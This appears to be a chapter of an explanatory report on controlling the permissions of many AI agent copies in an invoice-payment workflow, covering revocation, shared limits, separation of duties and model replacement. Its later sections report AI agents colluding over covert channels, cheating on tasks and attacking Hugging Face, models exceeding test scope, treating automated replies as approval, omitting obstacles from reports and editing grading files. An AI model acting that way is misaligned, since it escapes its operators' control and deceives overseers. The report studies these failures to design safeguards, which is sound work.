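Suppose the manager discovers at 10:00 that an attacker has changed the instructions shared by all 40 instances. She withdraws the invoice agent's permissions, and the authorization server stops issuing tokens to it. But the instances still have tokens that last up to 15 minutes, and the services they call accept any token that has not expired.

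If each instance takes one action every 30 seconds, it can take 30 more actions in 15 minutes. Forty instances can take:

40 × 30 = 1,200 further actions

This is the worst case, in which every instance renewed its token just before 10:00. If the renewals were evenly spread over the previous 15 minutes, the total would be about 600.

Liu and colleagues give a general formula for this exposure:

v × (TTL + δ)

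Here v is the rate of actions, TTL ("time to live") is how long a token lasts, and δ is the delay before news of the withdrawal arrives. The 40 instances together take 80 actions a minute. If the authorization server kept issuing tokens for two minutes after the manager's decision, the maximum would rise from 1,200 to 1,360 actions.

The company can reduce the number in several ways:

| Arrangement | Most further actions after the server records the withdrawal |
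|---|---|
| 15-minute tokens, no other check | 1,200 |
| 15-minute tokens, each good for five actions | 200 |
| One-minute tokens, no other check | 80 |
| Services check the token's status before every action | 0 |

South favours limits on the number of actions because a fast agent can do a lot before even a short token expires. However, someone has to count the actions, and a busy instance would use up a limit of five actions in two and a half minutes. With one-minute tokens, each instance has to contact the authorization server every minute, so work stops soon after the server fails.

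In a status check, the payment system queries the authorization server to find out whether a token is still valid. This gives the manager the most control but adds a message for each action. The company also has to decide what happens when the server doesn't respond. Refusing the request is safer for payments, while reading a delivery record could perhaps continue.

The authorization server can also notify services that access has been withdrawn, instead of waiting for them to check. South describes the Shared Signals Framework, which lets systems send one another these notices almost immediately. A notice works only if each service receives it and acts on it, and some of those services may be run by other companies.

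Sub-agents make withdrawal harder because revoking a token does not automatically revoke a second token obtained from it through token exchange, as Jones and colleagues explain, although a particular system may add this. So if the manager revokes instance 7's token at 10:02, its sub-agent may still be able to pay until 10:15. If instance 7 crashes, the sub-agent may likewise keep working and be able to pay until then, although no instance is waiting for its answer.

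Revoking tokens is also only a temporary fix if the agent can get new ones. South distinguishes revocation from de-provisioning, which removes the agent's identity and all its access. For a compromised agent, an administrator has to delete its registration as well as its tokens. Otherwise the next instance could pass attestation and get new tokens.

### Withdrawing one link in a network of agents

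Delegation often forms a network rather than a single chain. Suppose the finance manager authorises the invoice agent and a purchasing agent, and both delegate to the same delivery checker, which then delegates to the haulier's tracking agent. If the manager withdraws only the invoice agent's delegation to the delivery checker, the checker should be able to keep working for the purchasing agent.

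Liu and colleagues' rule for this situation is:

T(e, G) = reach(G) ∖ reach(G ∖ {e})

G is the network of delegations, and e is the withdrawn delegation. "Reach" means all the agents with at least one valid path from a trusted starting point, here the manager. T is the set of agents that lose their authority because they had a path before the withdrawal but have none after it.

In the example, T is empty because the delivery checker and the tracking agent still have a path through the purchasing agent. A simpler system that cancelled everything below the withdrawn delegation would wrongly stop both. Without the purchasing agent, both should lose access, but a system that could detect only the manufacturer's own agents would stop the delivery checker but not the haulier's tracking agent.

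The software has to calculate the effects of simultaneous withdrawals together. If the manager withdraws both delegations to the delivery checker, calculating each withdrawal separately would not stop the checker, because each calculation would still include the other path. In random networks, Liu and colleagues found that combining separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

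They also tested the rule on LangGraph, a framework for building multi-agent systems, running 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent received authority from more than one other agent. In all 320 withdrawals where an agent had a second valid path, VERA left that agent's authority in place, whereas cancelling everything below the withdrawn delegation removed it.

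Liu and colleagues used their own rule to define the right answer, so the perfect score shows only that the software applies the rule correctly and that simpler methods give different results. The workflows were controlled examples, so they don't show how common the problem is in real companies. The prototype was fast enough to be practical, taking about half a second to verify a withdrawal in a network of 2,000 agents. It needs to do this when a withdrawal arrives, not before each action.

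The rule applies only where any one valid path is enough. If a payment requires approval from both the invoice agent and the purchasing agent, losing either approval should stop it. The rule also has to be applied to each permission separately. If the purchasing agent let the delivery checker read delivery records but not email vendors, the delivery checker should keep only its permission to read the records.

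How much access the manager should withdraw also depends on her reason. If she is reorganising work, the second path should survive. If an attacker has taken over the delivery checker, she should remove all of its access, whoever granted it. Liu and colleagues accept that this broader revocation is appropriate when someone has stolen an agent's key. They don't specify how quickly a withdrawal must be communicated, so a system could calculate T correctly and still permit hundreds of further actions.

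### What withdrawal can no longer stop

Even an immediate withdrawal may come too late for work already under way. Zhou and Zhang argue that its effect should depend on how far an operation has progressed. For invoice 2207, the possibilities include:

| State of the payment | What withdrawing the grant does | What else may be necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet requested | The payment system refuses the request | Nothing |
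| In the agent platform's queue | Stops it only if the platform checks the grant again before sending | A check just before sending |
| Submitted but not completed | Does not cancel it | The payment system has to cancel it |
| Submitted, but no reply arrived | Blocks another attempt and leaves the first one unresolved | Ask the payment system what happened |
| Completed | Does not reverse it | Ask the vendor for the money back |

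Vuppala's design for access requests includes a check for the case in the second row. Just before the system gives an employee access to a dashboard, it confirms that she is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard. If she has changed jobs since she asked, the process pauses.

In the third row, the manager has to be careful about what she withdraws, because the invoice agent's 12 permissions include cancelling payments. Removing all of them at once would stop the agent from cancelling the payment it had just submitted. If the agent may be compromised, removing everything is still right, but the manager then has to cancel the payment herself.

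Unanswered requests are especially hard to handle when they come from agents. Vuppala's protection against duplicates works only if the retry is identical, but Zhou and Zhang warn that an agent may make a new plan after a timeout. It might split the €4,150 into two payments of €2,075, which would look like new requests. Until the payment system confirms what happened to the first request, the platform should treat the €4,150 as possibly spent and keep a record of the grant that authorised it.

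Information is harder to take back than a payment. Withdrawing a sub-agent's permission to read the vendor register stops future reads, but bank details it has already read may remain in its context, in saved notes or in the model supplier's logs. The company needs separate controls on those copies. If the sub-agent has already emailed the details to an outsider, the manager can warn the vendor, but changing the sub-agent's permissions will not recall the email.

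## Many copies under one grant

Even if nobody withdraws the invoice agent's permissions and every instance stays within them, the 40 instances can together do something the finance manager would never have approved. Her grant caps payments at €20,000 a day. If the payment system applies the cap to each instance separately, the instances can pay out:

40 × €20,000 = €800,000 a day

Restarts can raise the total. If the payment system tracks spending by instance name, and a restarted instance gets a new name, its count starts again from zero. If every instance spent its full cap, restarted once and spent the cap again, the total would be €1.6 million.

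Limits on access to information add up in the same way. Permission to look up 25 vendors' bank details a day is modest for one instance, but 40 instances could collect the details of 1,000 vendors in a day.

Dividing the cap equally would keep the total at €20,000 but leave each instance with only €500. None could then pay invoice 2207, for €4,150, even if the company had spent nothing else that day, so the instances need to draw on one shared limit.

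### One counter for all the instances

Zhou and Zhang illustrate the problem with an agent that has permission to buy one item. It authorizes two purchasing agents to buy one item each. Neither has more permission than its parent, so the attenuation rule holds, but together they can buy two. Zhou and Zhang propose a shared record of how much of the limit the agents have used or reserved. Once one agent reserves the right to buy the item, the other can't buy one.

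For the invoice agent, the record would be a counter with two totals, the money already spent and the money reserved for payments in progress. A new payment could go ahead only if:

spent + reserved + new payment ≤ €20,000

The counter has to check the total and make the reservation in a single operation. Suppose the instances have spent €17,000 when instance 7 wants to pay €2,500 and instance 12 wants to pay €2,000:

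| | Check first, record later | Check and reserve in one operation |
|---|---|---|
| Instance 7 asks | €3,000 is available | The counter reserves €2,500 |
| Instance 12 asks | €3,000 is still available | Only €500 is available, so the counter refuses |
| Payments made | €2,500 and €2,000 | €2,500 |
| Total for the day | €21,500 | €19,500 |

Ordinary databases can do this, but a simple log file may not. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) reports that a log of agents' actions silently lost 9.66% of its records when two programs wrote to it at the same time, and 31.32% when eight did. If the invoice instances kept their count in such a log and it lost 31% of their payments, they could spend about €29,000 before the count reached €20,000.

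With a reliable counter, a payment would go through these steps:

1. The platform gives the payment an identifier, such as "invoice-2207".
2. Instance 7 asks the counter to reserve €4,150 under that identifier. The counter confirms that the grant is still valid and that enough money is left, then makes the reservation. It also records which version of the grant authorised the payment.
3. Instance 7 submits the payment with the same identifier. The payment system refuses any payment without a reservation.
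4. If the payment system confirms the payment, the counter moves €4,150 from "reserved" to "spent". If the payment system rejects it, the counter releases the money.
5. If no answer arrives, the reservation stays in place. Any retry carries the same identifier, so the payment system can recognise it and avoid paying twice.

A crash between steps 2 and 3 leaves money reserved for a payment that nobody submitted. The counter can't distinguish this from a submitted payment whose confirmation was lost, so it shouldn't release the money after a fixed time. It first has to check with the payment system whether the payment was submitted.

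All 40 instances also depend on the counter, so payments stop if it fails. An instance could reserve €1,000 at a time for a batch of small invoices and return what it didn't use. It would contact the counter less often, but the other instances couldn't spend the reserved money in the meantime.

Some systems for agents already track shared budgets. Zhou and Zhang describe one called Bounded Agents, which keeps a history of each session and rejects forbidden combinations of actions. Its guarantee for combined agents assumes that the system decides on requests one at a time, and that assumption fails in the left-hand column of the table.

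A shared limit has to cover every copy, so it should attach to the role or the owner. A reservation should attach to a single task. The instance's identity is useful for recording which copy made the reservation, but a limit attached to that identity would give each new copy its own full allowance.

### When an agent changes its plan after a timeout

Step 5 works well for conventional software, which retries by sending the same request with the same identifier. It can fail with an agent that makes a new plan instead, as Zhou and Zhang's warning about timeouts implied.

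If the unanswered €4,150 payment did go through, and instance 7 retries it as two payments of €2,075, each under a new identifier, the vendor receives €8,300 in total. The counter doesn't prevent this either, because €8,300 is well below the daily cap.

A better design ties the identifier to the debt instead of the request. The platform, not the agent, would derive it from the invoice, and the counter would allow at most €4,150 in total for invoice 2207. The unanswered payment has already reserved the full amount, so the counter would reject both smaller payments. It would also reject a payment from instance 12 if the same invoice had ended up in its queue.

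This still leaves two gaps. If the vendor sends the invoice by email and by post, the platform may record it twice under different numbers. If the agent can also pay with a company card, the card system has to use the same counter, or the agent can avoid the limit by switching tools.

### Separation of duties

A perfect counter would still let the agent pay €20,000 a day to the wrong people. Companies usually guard against this with separation of duties, the rule that whoever proposes a payment can't also approve it. The month-one grant lets one instance both prepare and submit a payment. The finance manager could split the job into two roles, "payment preparer" and "payment approver".

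In their proposed NIST standard for role-based access control, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2001) define two forms of the rule. Each consists of a set of roles and a number n, which is at least 2:

- **Static separation:** no user can be assigned n or more roles from the set.
- **Dynamic separation:** a user can be assigned all of the roles, but can't activate n or more of them in one session.

With the two payment roles and n = 2, static separation means nobody ever has both roles, and dynamic separation means nobody uses both at once.

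Two copies of the invoice agent can satisfy either form. Instance 7 prepares a payment and instance 12 approves it. They have different identities, each has one role, and each works in its own session. But they run the same model with the same instructions, so in effect the same agent prepares and approves the payment.

Giving each instance its own identity makes it easier to separate duties and also helps investigators. If all 40 instances shared the name "invoice-agent", static separation would prevent that name from having both the roles for preparing and approving payments. Dynamic separation has a further weakness when agents restart, because an instance with both roles can prepare a payment in one session and approve it in the next. To prevent this, the payment system has to record which subject prepared each payment and refuse that subject's approval in any later session.

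Ferraiolo and colleagues explain that separation of duty works for people because serious fraud or error then requires collusion, which organisations make less likely by choosing people with "different skills or divergent interests". Copies have the same skills, and probably the same interests, so this reasoning doesn't apply to them even though the formal rule does.

Counting users is a poor substitute for that reasoning. In *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, Li, Tripunitara and Bizri describe a static separation-of-duty policy as one that requires at least a certain number of users to cooperate. When the users are employees, each extra user required is another person to persuade. But the invoice agent has permission to start sub-agents, so it could start its own approver.

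Current systems for agents still use rules of this kind. *ContextNest* (2026) controls the documents that agents rely on. In its "governed" mode, whoever writes a version of a document can't publish it. The software enforces this rule where programs submit changes, so nobody can avoid it by switching to a different user interface. Two copies of an agent could still satisfy it if they had separate identities. According to an industry analysis cited by Jing, a human can't approve their own request, but agents can do so by sending requests through one another.

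### Dividing permissions and dividing judgement

Separating identical copies can still help if each copy is allowed to do different things. In *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that extend and improve themselves, one agent can build a program and another can run it. The builder can't run the finished program, the runner can't change it, and neither can access the network. An agent can also issue grants to the agents it starts, but never to itself.

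These limits don't depend on the agents having different opinions. The earlier idea of splitting the invoice agent's job between one instance that reads and another that pays doesn't either. If a malicious email fools the first instance, that instance still can't send money. The second has the same weights and might be just as easy to fool, but it never receives the email.

This protects against some attacks but not against a plausible mistake, such as the first instance misreading €4,150 as €41.50 or matching the invoice to the wrong order. The second instance has to notice the mistake, which is less likely if the two make the same errors.

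### How much a second copy adds

Suppose each checker misses 5% of bad payments. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss the same one is:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

If the errors are correlated, the chance is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is the error rate of each checker and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. With p = 0.05 and ρ = 0.6, it comes to 0.0025 + 0.0285, or about 3.1%. These are illustrative numbers, but they make the difference easy to see:

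| Correlation between errors | Bad payments that both checkers miss, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25 |
| 0.6 | 310 |
| 1 | 500 |

One checker alone would miss 500 cases. A second checker would catch 95% of those if its errors were independent of the first's, but fewer than half if their errors had a correlation of 0.6.

Researchers have measured how similar different models' mistakes are. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer:

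| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The 60% measures how often the models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The formula depends on how often both are wrong, so it would be a mistake to enter the 60% as a correlation of 0.6. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a payment, there is only one wrong answer, so two mistaken checkers always agree.

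Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same company on the HuggingFace leaderboard agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often, with other factors held constant. More accurate models also agreed more often. Models from different companies can make the same errors too. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

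Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a similarity measure that is closer to what the formula needs. In simplified form, it is:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. The full measure also accounts for how confident the models are. The simplified version equals ρ for yes-or-no decisions by two checkers with equal error rates.

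Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge 39 other models' answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. In one example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model got 51% correct and the small Qwen model 41%. Goel and colleagues also found that more able models made more similar mistakes.

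These results are a good reason to distrust a second AI checker's approval, but the models are now old and the tests were mostly exam questions. Neither paper measured two copies of one model checking payments, and there seems to be no published figure for that. Copies are probably at least as similar as different models from the same company.

Copies of the same model may not behave identically. Jing asked three models to decide whether 150 commands should go ahead, and gave each model every command five times. Repeated runs of the same case agreed only 48.7–71.3% of the time, even with the models' randomness setting at zero, so a second copy will catch some mistakes by luck.

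The same variation becomes a weakness if any copy can give the approval. Suppose each of 40 approvers has an independent 5% chance of accepting a certain fraudulent invoice. An attacker who can resubmit the invoice until one of them accepts it has this chance of success:

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%

If the copies always made the same decision, the chance would stay at 5%. Differences between checkers help when all must approve and hurt when one approval is enough. So if one instance refuses an invoice, every other instance should refuse it too until a person reviews it.

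### A different model, a fixed rule or a person

A different model can catch errors that a copy would repeat. In Jing's tests, one model treated the words "please execute this" as permission and allowed every dangerous command, while the other two sometimes required confirmation even for harmless deletions. But despite instructions to seek approval, 78.1% of the dangerous commands went ahead across the three models. If every available model is easy to fool in the same way, combining two of them adds little protection.

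A fixed rule doesn't share the model's blind spots, because it doesn't use a model. Jing built a system with a planner that proposes actions, a gate that approves or refuses them, an executor that carries them out and an auditor that reviews the records. Ordinarily, only the planner is a language model. The gate follows fixed rules, like Progent's checker. Each approval covers one specific file and can be used only once. In Jing's benchmark of 313 cases, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 98.3% with no controls to 7.7% with the system, which also refused 11.1% of harmless tasks.

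Much of that improvement came from the sandbox, which limits what a running command can reach. Without it, attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time. One researcher ran these tests on his own system, simulated some of the sandbox's behaviour, and excluded attacks in which several agents cooperate. The results support combining fixed rules with sandboxes, but they don't show how well the system would cope with 40 agents working together.

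For invoices, a rule can check that the bank account matches the register and that the goods arrived. The result would be the same whichever instance made the request. The rule can't verify that an email about a vendor's new account really came from that vendor.

The finance manager can phone the vendor and ask. She could also lose her job over a mistake, and a copy may have no comparable reason to be careful. Her approval is less independent if she reads only the agent's summary, because the agent's misunderstandings then become hers. A sensible division would be to check every payment against fixed rules, have a different model review unusual invoices, and have the finance manager review changes to bank details using the original email.

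### Communication as a permission

All of these checks can fail if the instances can exchange messages. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa's rule, for example, prevents a single session from combining untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send information out. If instance 7 can read bank details and instance 12 can email strangers, a message between them can create the forbidden combination, even though neither session breaks the rule.

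Sending a message to another instance is therefore an operation on a resource, like reading a file, and needs its own permission. Among 40 instances there are 40 × 39 = 1,560 possible one-way connections. None of the 12 permissions in the month-one grant mentions them.

The instances may be able to communicate anyway, because they can all read and edit the vendor register. One could leave a note in a vendor's record for another to find. An administrator who meant only to let them edit vendor records has also let them send each other messages.

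### The Hugging Face incident

Something similar happened on a much larger scale before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, discussed earlier. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, supposedly isolated from one another, to test its models' hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI.

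Roughly 1,200 of the agents had found a way to communicate. Between 8 and 13 July, they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, many of its workloads used the same credential for an internal service that supplied software packages. In May, agents began using that service as a message board, leaving notes for one another. They did this with the access OpenAI had given them and did not exploit any vulnerability. That access was reasonable for one agent, but sharing it among many agents also let them communicate.

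In early July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, among other repairs. On 8 July, agents found another way to leave messages through the rebuilt service. Agents also exploited software vulnerabilities to reach the internet, which went far beyond their permissions. Removing the credential was worthwhile, but it didn't restore the isolation OpenAI had intended.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and 93% of the problems discussed on the message board came from those 198. Agents that couldn't succeed alone looked for ways to cheat, shared what they learned and divided up the work. METR estimates that one agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents took risks with their own tasks to get information for the group. The group reached milestones that METR thinks no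 agent could have reached alone.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents could pool work and computing power from separate test runs. Limits on each run therefore didn't limit the group, just as 40 separate caps together allow €800,000 in payments.

OpenAI also describes an agent that paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Formally, one subject proposed an action and another approved it, but neither had the authority to do so.

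The investigators had good access, working from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, but they missed a small fraction of the activity and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says that, except where noted, the removals didn't matter to its conclusions.

The incident is strong evidence that a large group of agents can cooperate against their operator's wishes, but much weaker evidence of how often this would happen in an accounts department. OpenAI had switched off many safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and the model behind most of the activity was a research version it never intended to release. In later tests, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used its production software and instructions.

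Those tests also offer some support for having a second AI check agents' actions. OpenAI's coding product has an optional mode in which another model reviews risky actions before they happen. In preliminary experiments on records of the incident, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The reviewer wasn't trying to solve the agents' tasks, which may matter as much as having different weights. However, OpenAI was testing its own product, and it did so after the fact, so the agents had no chance to adapt to the reviewer.

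### Isolating instances that have work to share

OpenAI trains models to work together through an official tool, but objects to channels that agents improvise between separate tasks. It plans stronger isolation around each agent and around the services that agents share, with separate controls so that one failure doesn't expose everything. It is also building tools that can stop all test runs of a certain type at once, which is more useful against a group of agents than stopping them one by one.

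The finance manager could start from a similar default. An instance could exchange messages only with its own sub-agents, and only through the platform, which would record them. *L3M* also bars an agent that prepares a message from delivering it, and that restriction would fit here. The platform could also require fixed fields, such as an order number and a delivery date, instead of free text. Each instance would have its own credential for shared services, and edits to the vendor register would go through a form with no notes field.

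Complete isolation would waste useful information. If instance 12 recognises a fraudulent email, the other 39 should not have to discover the fraud themselves. Instance 12 could report the vendor to the platform, which would suspend payments to that vendor from every instance until the finance manager had looked at the email. A fooled instance could delay a vendor's payment by mistake, but it could not give the other instances new instructions.

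## Permissions after the model is retrained or replaced

In month three, the supplier replaces the model that all 40 invoice instances use, so any new fault will affect all of them on the same day. The finance manager has to decide whether to keep the permissions she granted in month one. Re-authorization means making a fresh decision on existing permissions after an agent has changed. It takes time and may delay payments, so it is only worth doing if a new version might use the same permissions differently.

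### How versions differ in keeping to their limits

On 28 September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the scope of a simulated security test more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

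AISI tested Astra before its release and switched off the filters that normally block such attacks. The model may also have noticed that it was in a simulation. The result therefore doesn't show how often Astra would exceed its limits in an accounts department, but it is good evidence that the rate can differ several-fold between two versions from one supplier.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked, so a company using only those models would have had no reason to notice that its automatic replies were ambiguous.

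OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions, take excessive access or get around controls in realistic workplace settings. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra* reports that in a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, without the usual safeguards, Astra never exceeded its permissions, while Sol did so in 48% of cases. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that another simulation produced 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks and 73 for Sol. However, Astra searched for credentials more often.

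OpenAI was testing its own product, but both sets of results could be right because they cover different tasks. Neither set covers invoices, so the finance manager can't conclude from them that a newer model is safer or more dangerous for her purposes.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan after internal tests. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, or on accurately telling users what it had done. Customers whose software always switches to the newest version rely on the supplier to judge whether that version meets the bar.

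OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises at prices 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's for the text that customers send and receive. This gives customers a good reason to switch quickly. Blogger thezvi's post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. An invoice agent, for example, might not report that a delivery record is missing.

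Versions also differ in ability. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which AISI told models to take control of part of a hardened simulated company network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. Even so, a permission that was harmless because the old model couldn't exploit it may be dangerous when a more capable model inherits it.

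Retraining can also change more than the developer intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further, on a narrow set of coding answers with undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. This did not happen when the user in each training example asked for flawed code for a security class. Ordinary retraining may have much smaller side effects, but a supplier's statement that an update "only improves invoice reading" is weak evidence that nothing else changed.

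### Detecting a new model

The most direct check is a hash of the weights. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, which changes if even one weight changes. If the manufacturer ran the model on its own servers, the platform could compute the hash each time an instance started and withhold payment credentials from any version the finance manager had not approved.

In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) build an agent's identity from such a hash, a record of its behaviour, a link to its owner and a cryptographic key that distinguishes it from other copies. They acknowledge that outsiders can't recheck the hash while the agent is running, because the developer keeps the weights secret. If somebody swaps the model, the public record still shows the old hash.

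*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) bases an agent's identity on its program instead. The system, BAID, combines fingerprints of the program and its configuration with the owner's identifier and a name. The agent supplies a zero-knowledge proof that lets the payment system confirm the registered program ran correctly without seeing its code or settings. Each step's proof also verifies the previous step's proof, so nobody can remove or reorder a step without being detected.

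When the program calls a model on a supplier's server, BAID's proof shows only that the reply came from that server. Like SPIRE, BAID therefore misses the supplier's change of model in month three. Yet correcting one line of the program's code would give the agent a new identity. BAID helps against somebody who substitutes a different program, which is not the problem the finance manager has.

Hardware attestation could help the manufacturer check which version of the model the supplier is running. Some processors can load a program into a protected area, compute a hash of it and sign the hash with a built-in key. If the supplier loaded its weights this way, the manufacturer could check the signature remotely. The supplier would have to offer the service and state which hash belongs to which version. The check would also have to cover the machine that handles each request, because a supplier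 with many servers could send one request to an attested machine and the next to a different one. Ramil and colleagues leave this hardware out so that their design stays widely compatible.

Behavioural tests need no cooperation from the supplier. Ramil and colleagues compare an agent's recent behaviour, such as its response time and how often it refuses requests, with its usual behaviour. Their system raises an alarm if, for at least one measure:

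|observed value − usual value| > tolerance

The paper proves that this monitoring detects any swap that moves a measured value far enough. If every value stays within its tolerance, the swap goes undetected. For example, the new model could send the usual 4% of invoices to a person for review but choose the wrong ones. An alarm also doesn't identify the cause, since slow replies may come from a new model or a busy server. The paper's example uses a 30-day window, during which the invoice agent could pay out €600,000 under its €20,000 daily cap.

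A fixed set of questions can also fail to detect that a model has been replaced. Qin, Luan and colleagues (*Governable Individuals*, 2026) gave a 24-item test to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which come from different companies. The two models answered all 24 items identically, so the test could not have detected a swap between them. A longer test might have distinguished them, but it would still measure only the behaviour its questions covered, and a supplier that learned the questions could prepare for them.

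| Method | What it can confirm | What it misses when a supplier serves the model |
|---|---|---|
| Weight hash | Which file of weights somebody has | The customer has no file to check and has to trust the supplier's statement |
| BAID | Which program ran, and which server replied | Which model on that server wrote the reply |
| Hardware attestation | Which weights a particular machine loaded | Requests that go to other machines, or everything if the supplier doesn't offer it |
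| Behavioural test | That the tested behaviour has not changed much | Any difference outside the test or within its tolerance |

For a remote model, the finance manager therefore depends heavily on her contract with the supplier. It should let her stay on a named version and give her notice of a replacement, with a period in which both versions are available. She can use behavioural tests to look for changes that the supplier didn't announce.

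### Governable Individuals

Qin and colleagues avoid basing identity on the model at all. They write about robots that keep learning after delivery, so a hash of the weights would be out of date after the first update. They attach the robot's identity to a written contract instead. For the invoice agent, their scheme would work like this:

1. The owner writes a contract that a machine can read. It covers the agent's purpose, prohibited actions, maximum permissions, skills and memory format, and specifies who may update the agent and how to audit it. For a robot, it also lists the bodies that the agent may use.
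2. Software computes a hash of the contract. This hash is the agent's public identity, and anyone with the contract can recompute it.
3. A checker outside the model examines every action the agent proposes and allows only those whose effects fall within the contract.
4. The agent may learn, store memories and add skills within those limits. The software logs these changes, and the hash stays the same.
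5. Any change that widens the limits needs the owner's signature and produces a new hash. The agent can narrow its limits without a signature.

The agent can't get around the fifth rule by trading one permission for another. *Governed Individuation*, the companion technical report (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), explains that a new contract needs a signature if it allows anything the old one did not, whatever else it removes.

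The checker judges actions by their effects because names are easy to change. If the agent proposes an action called "update contact details" that would alter a vendor's bank account, the checker would treat it as a change to bank details, whereas a check on the name might approve it.

Qin and colleagues also guard against dangerous combinations of permitted actions. They count the flow of information from one action to another as a separate effect, which the contract can forbid even if it allows both actions. For example, the contract can allow the invoice agent to read one vendor's bank details and to send emails, but forbid it from emailing those details to another vendor.

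They prove a limit on the chance that an agent ever exceeds its contract during a run:

P(at least one action exceeds the contract) ≤ δ_A + δ_impl + δ_hash

Here δ_A is the chance that the checker wrongly approves at least one action, δ_impl is the chance that something bypasses the checker, and δ_hash is the chance that somebody substitutes a different contract behind the same hash. The proof assumes that the learning parts of the agent can't edit the contract, the checker or the store of signatures. Under that assumption, the limit holds however bad the agent's judgement is.

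#### What the tests found

The main test used 32 disguised attacks on a software system. They had four forbidden aims: altering the file that graded the agent's work, reading a secret, changing a policy and tampering with a log. Qin and colleagues tried eight disguises for each and ran the same attacks against four checkers:

| Checker | Attacks wrongly approved |
|---|---|
| Checks the action's name or stated purpose | 24 of 32 (75%) |
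| Searches for forbidden text | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Works out in advance which file the action will reach | 8 of 32 (25%) |
| Also traces which file the action opens as it runs | 0 of 32 (0%) |

The results are a strong argument against checking names alone. The tracer's result of zero is less conclusive, because Qin and colleagues built the tracer after seeing some of these attacks defeat the weaker checkers. New attacks designed by someone else would be a harder test.

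In another experiment, small language models had to repair faulty code and were repeatedly told that it still failed. Without the checker, one model tried to edit the grading file in 27% of runs and another in 31%. Each model had a task on which it tried this in all 12 runs. With the checker, no forbidden edit went through. One model also solved one task legitimately in all 12 runs with the checker, up from nine without it. On the tasks where the models had tried to edit the grading file in every run, neither found a legitimate solution with or without the checker.

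Qin and colleagues also tested whether an agent could learn its limits from past refusals. The agent made fewer forbidden proposals on new tasks after working out a rule for itself. But a control that shuffled the refusals among the tasks worked as well or better, so the models had probably learned general caution rather than the owner's rule. With only seven new tasks per model, the differences were not statistically significant. The finance manager therefore has little reason to rely on telling the new model about the old one's mistakes.

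#### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee requires a sound verifier, a checker that never underestimates what an action will do. Qin and colleagues say that such checkers exist for restricted sets of actions, but that building one for every possible action is unsolved and in general impossible. A payment form with fixed fields for the invoice, account and amount is a good candidate for such a checker. An email is much harder to check, because software would have to work out whether a friendly sentence commits the company to a higher price.

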